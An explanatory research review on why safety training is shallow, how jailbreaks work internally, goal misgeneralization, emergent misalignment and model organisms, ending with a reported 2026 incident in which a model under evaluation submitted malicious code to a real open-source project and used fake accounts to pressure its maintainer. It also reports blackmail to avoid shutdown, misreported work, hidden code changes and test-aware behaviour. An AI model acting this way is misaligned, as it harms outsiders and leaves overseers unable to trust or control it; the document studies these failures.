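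*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some of the evidence that safety training has limited reach. It studies OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The directions in the model's internal numerical values that separate moral from neutral text settled during pretraining, and later training rotated them only once. The direction that controls refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its closest counterpart before safety training. Removing it cut refusals from 25% to zero but hardly affected the model's moral judgements. This makes it plausible that safety training misses some of what a model can do, but it doesn't show which requests it misses.

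As a third explanation, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply. Some of the evidence comes from correct refusals. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made base models, which had only been pretrained, begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by teaching a model how to begin a reply.

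To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summed over every possible next token w

Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to w, and q(w) is the probability that the base model gives to it. D is zero when the two models agree. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so after the opening of a reply, the two models continue in much the same way.

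The training data help explain this. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to help and then refuses. If a model nearly always opens with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what it would have written after a different opening. When Qi and colleagues added examples that turn from harmful text to a refusal, the model resisted several kinds of attack better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that how far into a reply safety training has an effect depends on the method. Average suppression of harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with training in stages.

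### Measuring harm and refusal separately

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in models' internal activations that controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Researchers usually find this direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Because the model succeeds on all of these requests, harm and refusal always occur together, so the direction could represent either.

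Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including both kinds of failure: harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. They first tested chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on requests without jailbreaks. They measured internal values at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that show the user has finished. They had noticed that models refused much less often without those markers.

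At each point, they averaged the values for refused harmful requests (R) and for answered harmless requests (A). They then compared the values h of any other request with both averages:

score = cos(h, R) − cos(h, A)

A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. The failures gave opposite results at the two points:

| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
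|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

So the earlier values reflect whether the request is harmful, while the later ones reflect what the model is about to do. The wrong refusals also suggest that the earlier values don't just match dangerous-sounding words. Wrongly refused requests presumably tend to sound dangerous, yet the earlier values still grouped them with harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that the internal values for wrongly refused requests overlapped with those for requests the model answered.

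Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the later values might still represent harm, with the model having changed its assessment by then. They added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the internal values for a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

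A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may produce words that sound like refusal without representing a general decision to decline. This doesn't weaken the evidence for a separate harm direction, but it makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents.

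### What changes when a jailbreak succeeds

Zhao and colleagues applied the same scores to jailbreaks that used odd strings of characters, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal score was negative overall, but for some jailbreaks the harm score stayed high. In those cases the model answered even though its internal values still indicated a harmful request. A detector based on the harm score correctly classified 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to spot unsafe content.

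Chua and colleagues found the same separation in five model families, but they also found that jailbreaks don't all work in the same way. The table gives the signals in Llama-3.1-8B before it began to reply:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

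The reworded requests are hard to explain with any simple account, because the model answered them despite the refusal signal. During the reply, both signals returned strongly for the first two types and weakly for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harm while it is writing, but too late to stop. However, they found the later harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it might only reflect the subject of the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that models do recognise harm while writing. Researchers took the markers that normally begin a reply and inserted them partway through a harmful answer. The harm signal was much clearer at those markers than in the words of the answer.

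Matched comparisons give a better test, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic as well as harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same topic and format, and put both into the same role-play. If r is the difference in internal values between the two versions without the role-play and d is the difference with it, then the share of the distinction that survives is

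(d · r) / (r · r)

In three models, when the role-play removed a refusal, this share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. When the model still refused, most of the signal was also lost, and the share where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30. We need these failed jailbreaks to tell how much of the drop comes from role-play in general.

The high share at the request is partly unavoidable. These models process text in order, so words after a request cannot change the internal values at the request. Only the parts of the role-play that came before the request could have weakened the distinction there.

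Reversing the changes at the start of the reply brought refusals back, so these values affect the model's behaviour. But reversing the effect of the role-play's scenario also increased refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The intervention mostly seems to make a model refuse more, whatever the request.

Refusal also probably has more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) identified several that work independently. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), the best single direction ranked a refusal above a harmful answer about 73% of the time, while a probe that used all the internal values did so 85% of the time, though the sample had only 70 cases. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) described a way to selectively reduce Gemma-2-9B's refusals of one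 category of request. Refusal also differs between model families. Reblitz-Richardson found that it depends on a narrow harm signal in OLMo 3 but draws on broader moral content in Llama.

### Do jailbreaks reveal a model's true aims?

Some jailbroken models give harmful help even though their internal activations still mark the request as harmful. If a person knowingly did this, we would conclude that they didn't care much about the harm. If safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply, refusal seems to hide how the model would otherwise behave, and a jailbreak seems to reveal it.

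The comparison with a person assumes that the model has aims of its own. But developers also train models to do what users ask, and a model with no harmful aims and a strong tendency to follow instructions would answer a jailbreak prompt too. A jailbreak is therefore about as likely to succeed on that model as on one that has harmful aims, so its success is little evidence of which kind of model it is. Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for would be much better evidence of harmful aims.

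Safety training probably reorganises how a model produces harmful answers, so the mask also seems to be the wrong picture of it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero, which greatly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks and left most other abilities largely intact. The model could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Harmful answers were much easier to remove this way from safety-trained models than from base models, which suggests this reorganisation. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of safety training is hard to separate from that of additional training in general.

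Another reply is that an unusual input may put a model into a state that ordinary use never produces. An altered picture of a dog can make a classifier label it a frog, but nobody would take this as evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary pictures of dogs. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, produced such a state by adding a "compliant persona" direction to the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the responses complied, and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise broken. It would be strange to treat this behavior as the model's true character. The reply is less convincing for role-play jailbreaks, which use ordinary language, and developers still have to worry about any state that users can produce.

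The best evidence against the claim comes from training the same model again. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, then measured how closely pairs of models agreed:

| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
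|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in later training | 0.984 |
| The random seed for pretraining, with the same data | 0.811 |
| The pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Models with the same data and safety training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, mostly because of the random seed. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on its counterpart from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks reveal aims a model picked up from its data and safety training, because two models that shared both should then fail on nearly the same prompts.

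The disagreement between runs grew after Chang and colleagues adjusted for how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. The remaining disagreement depended on particular pairings of template and request. This looks more like an accident of training than a sign that each run gives a model its own aims, because a model with the aim of helping with fraud should do so under many different wordings.

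Data accounted for 49% of the variation in failure rates between models, and the pretraining run accounted for 32%. A failure rate over many prompts is therefore better evidence of what developers put into a model than any single jailbreak. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale.

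## When good scores hide the wrong goal

A jailbreak reveals little about a model's aims, and good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. A goal here is whatever a system's behaviour seems to aim at across different situations, whether or not the system wants anything. If two goals would lead to the same actions in every situation a developer tests, a perfect score is equally likely under both, and further perfect scores won't show which goal the system has.

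### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a very clear example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent, the program that controls the player, by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

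The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It failed by the designers' standard, which was to collect the coin. It seems to have learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

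An example with invented numbers shows why moving the coin mattered. Suppose a coin-seeking agent and an end-seeking agent each die in 10% of levels. Suppose also that when the coin is away from the end of the level, the end-seeker picks it up 30% of the time because it happens to lie on the way, and the coin-seeker misses it 5% of the time.

| Level | Result | Chance for coin-seeker | Chance for end-seeker | Likelihood ratio |
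|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Gets the coin | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Coin at the end | Dies | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Coin moved | Gets the coin | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 for the coin |
| Coin moved | Dies | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Coin moved | Passes the coin and reaches the end | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12 for the end |

Even a million ordinary levels would not change the odds on which target the agent is pursuing. Deaths don't help either, because an agent can fall into a pit on the way to any target. The most informative result is a failure in which the agent's ability is intact. If an agent reaches the end but misses the coin, inability is a poor explanation, because it could probably have got the coin too.

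Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's route τ. One is that the agent pursues some goal R. The other is that it follows some fixed rule d, with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) p(R), summed over possible goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) p(d), summed over possible rules

An agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but its behaviour is, on average, better explained by pursuing a goal than by not pursuing one. In a small grid world, the calculated probability that a program was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that kept navigating to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

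The agent ignored the coin, but it might have been heading for the wall at the end or simply going right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether there was a coin made no noticeable difference to them.

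When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the tests, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, where the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

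These fixes worked because the researchers already knew which goals they had to separate. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour, and the training rewards never distinguished between the two.

### Identical lessons, different values

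Language models have the same problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to attachment to American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

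The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the cheese conversations, because they fitted both values. Asking questions on which the two values imply different answers was enough to reveal it, without either model having to fail at anything.

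### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change a model much more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the reply contains a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

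*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. This selection bias more than tripled the rate.

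Nobody had asked for anything harmful, as a user would in a jailbreak, and emergent misalignment seems fairly separate from jailbreaking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave an emergently misaligned model a standard jailbreak test and saw no strong effect.

Betley and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. They kept the same insecure replies but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, it could not have caused the misalignment by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the replies make sense without malicious intent only in the version where users asked for vulnerable code.

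A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), found that the clean result depended partly on the questions. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding wording about preparing materials for a class raised the rate to 7.1%, though GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The original control still shows that the reason for the request matters, but the standard questions did not reveal all of the models' misalignment.

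### Looking for the persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The team, at OpenAI, found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal values into 2.1 million features and narrowed them down in three steps:

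1. They measured how active each feature was before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They strengthened each of these in the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether it began to misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Weakening these features in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.
3. They read the texts that activated those ten most.

The most powerful feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who would write bad code makes the bad examples easier to predict, but it also strengthens that character's other habits.

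Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. With more bad examples, the score eventually rose too. So measuring internals distinguished models whose behaviour looked equally good. But finding an unknown problem would be harder, because Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had many failures to learn from.

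The effect also seemed easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on secure code, using fewer than 150 examples, the misaligned model's score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on another subject mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading and did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

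Dubiński and colleagues also found that good scores can hide misalignment. They retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, which brought misaligned answers to the standard questions close to zero. When they told the model to format its answers as Python, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more misalignment. A GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python instruction, 25.0% of its answers were misaligned.

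Rao and colleagues found a simpler problem in their own experiment. They trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which involved a different model and different data, but anyone repeating that work should check the length of the answers.

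### Rival explanations and replications

To test the persona account before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description of the speaker changed, so it had to be the source of any difference in the model's internal values. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

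The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so we would expect no spread anyway. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that the persona was there first. The teaching control also failed in this model, with the teaching version giving 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different mechanism, in which harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve the differences between its characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, the damage could not be the whole explanation.

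Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally showed a larger effect, so the low count is weak evidence about frontier models. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. But when given adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version.

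A low overall rate could also hide a large change in one behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had got worse.

### Good behaviour that spreads

Anthropic studied the opposite case in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted training that would stop this without covering every situation that might lead to it. Their main test averaged results across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.

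| Extra training | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The training examples in the second and third rows all show the assistant resisting the temptation, but those in the third more often explain why, and this cut the rate much further. A refusal without reasons could come from the goal of acting well or from a habit of avoiding one recognisable kind of trap. The stated reasons plausibly help to rule out the second explanation, much as the documents about cheese did, although the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

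The advice data were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice about it, but they were also the most efficient. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal here too. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

Training a model on scenarios like those in the test, which tempt it to misbehave, did not improve its results on separate automated audits. A developer's own evaluation can mislead here as the CoinRun score did, because a model trained on near-copies of a test will probably pass it whether or not its behaviour has improved more generally. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on these scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than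 Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Good examples helped even when they did not show Claude in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, few of which resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

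In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found a similar spread at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the new conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

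In these studies, researchers learned most from success on unfamiliar tests. The work began with a failure, since nobody would have written the advice data without the blackmail. But models given either kind of training did well on the original test, so it could not show which training had changed the model more generally. Even the broader results are incomplete. In later research on Anthropic's alignment blog, agents in other simulated workplaces altered records and hid a code change.

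### Do models trained to fail resemble ordinary ones?

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, named by analogy with laboratory mice. Emergently misaligned models are a common example, and there is a good case that they teach us about ordinary models. The persona features come from GPT-4o's ordinary training, and strengthening one is enough to make the ordinary model misbehave. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened such features in open models, got misalignment rates of up to 62%, and traced the features to web texts about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal values before the bad training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

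The case against model organisms is that the training used to make them damages them or leaves traces that ordinary training would not. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that most of the model organisms it tested, including emergently misaligned ones, became much less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions, even when they passed standard benchmarks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that what interpretability researchers find in model organisms depends strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. *On model organisms* compares some of them to animals that scientists have given a disease, and argues that they probably don't represent a naturally deceptive model well.

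The failures people meet in ordinary use also look unlike the behavior of a comic-book villain. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling sloppy work and making up excuses for stopping early.

Both sides seem right about different things. A model organism can show what an ordinary model contains and what training could turn it into, but not how often ordinary models go wrong, partly because researchers choose the organisms that fail most. Rao and colleagues used financial advice because earlier work had found it produced the strongest effect. That choice makes sense for studying a mechanism but would badly distort an estimate of risk.

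Some model organisms don't need to be typical. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes those that imitate realistic training from worst cases, which researchers build to be harder to handle than any real model. If a method for detecting hidden behaviour works on a worst case, it should work on an easier one, but only if the worst case really is harder for that method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 model organisms and found that narrow training had left obvious marks on their internal activations. A detection method could succeed by picking up those marks, but might then miss a model whose bad behaviour had developed gradually during ordinary training.

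## A test incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the model's hacking skills. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to misbehave. AISI then ran an experiment in which it replayed the attack hundreds of times, varying the information given to the model.

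AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then tried to get into the network through a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

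By AISI's standard, the model failed because it acted against people outside the exercise. Nobody had specifically told it not to deceive outsiders, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also exceeded the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

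AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have made an honest mistake about who was real, or it might have attacked them regardless of what it knew about them. The original transcript fits both explanations.

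### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to separate the two explanations as follows:

1. They went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work, because the full record grows too long.
2. They edited this summary. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and then added up to 16 clarifications, chosen at random. For example, one clarification put the maintainers outside the authorised targets, and another warned that the attack would affect real people.
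3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access invented realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real project.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

They ran 225 replays per model, 25 for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16. Across ten models, the model continued the attack or prepared for one in 42% of the replays.

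The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued in 25 of 25 replays. If an honest mistake had been the only cause, and the clarifications had corrected it even half the time, the chance of that result would have been about one in 33 million.

The separate questions show that Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from the summary. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

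Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which they rightly find concerning. The 22 replays in which it stopped are just as informative. A direct order usually prevented the attack, although information about who would be harmed had made no difference to the attack rate. A developer who knew only about the three failures might conclude that instructions don't work.

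The replays all begin in the middle of an attack, which is an important limitation. The summary already lists the next steps, so the model may treat the plan as approved. Anthropic suggests something like this in its own assessment, which Deutscher quotes, and calls it "momentum". A model that continued an attack because of momentum might never have started it if it had known from the beginning that the maintainer was real.

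### Models that stopped for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether models would begin such attacks, using 100 new simulated scenarios. Each started with a record of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
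|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

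Momentum from an attack already under way can't explain Mythos 5's 60%, although the record of failed attempts may have pushed the model towards extreme methods. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low because that model usually ran out of room for text before the run was due to end.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had perfect scores, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. In the replays of the July incident, where the model already had a working GitHub account, GPT-5.5 often continued the attack, while Opus 5.5 never did. The five hundred successes therefore didn't show that GPT-5.5 was willing to attack once the obstacles were gone.

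### Answers that don't match actions

Mythos 5 was one of several models whose actions disagreed with their answers. In the main comparison of replays, six of seven models, all except Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

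This limits what evaluators can learn from asking models about right and wrong. A correct answer shows that a model can make the right judgement, but not that it will act on that judgement several hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, but they did not have enough information about Mythos 5's training to test this.

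They also think Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for answering no. The most common reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the researchers judged that the file fits either explanation equally well, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

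They compiled 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer was real and people who know the right answer will find more faults in arguments for the wrong one. Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models, which is stronger evidence because a lack of ability can't easily explain it.

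The best evidence comes from the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, in which the researchers asked the same questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, though the results of its actions mostly pointed the other way. Opus 5, which the researchers had judge those results, found that they pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, gave no evidence either way in six, and supported a link in one.

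Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes this incident and three others the company had found to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier documents about its models, but this incident showed how severe they could become.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, or that somebody is testing its alignment. If it thinks its targets are fake, an attack is weaker evidence that it would harm real people. Similarly, good behaviour in what it thinks is a test is weaker evidence of how it acts when nobody is checking.

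Suppose one model attacks in 5% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test. Another suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in half of the rest. Both models attack in 5% of runs overall, so the overall rate has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't be used to distinguish them. The runs where the model suspects nothing would distinguish them, because the attack rates there are 5% and 50%. But a real model may suspect a test without writing it down, so researchers cannot sort the runs reliably by reading its reasoning.

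In the new scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the scenarios' purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Its attacks are therefore fairly good evidence of how it would behave outside a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is much harder to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July replays for the same reason.

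The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

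Models that suspect they are in a simulation are not excused for behaving badly, partly because they also suspect this in real use. OpenAI found this suspicion in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

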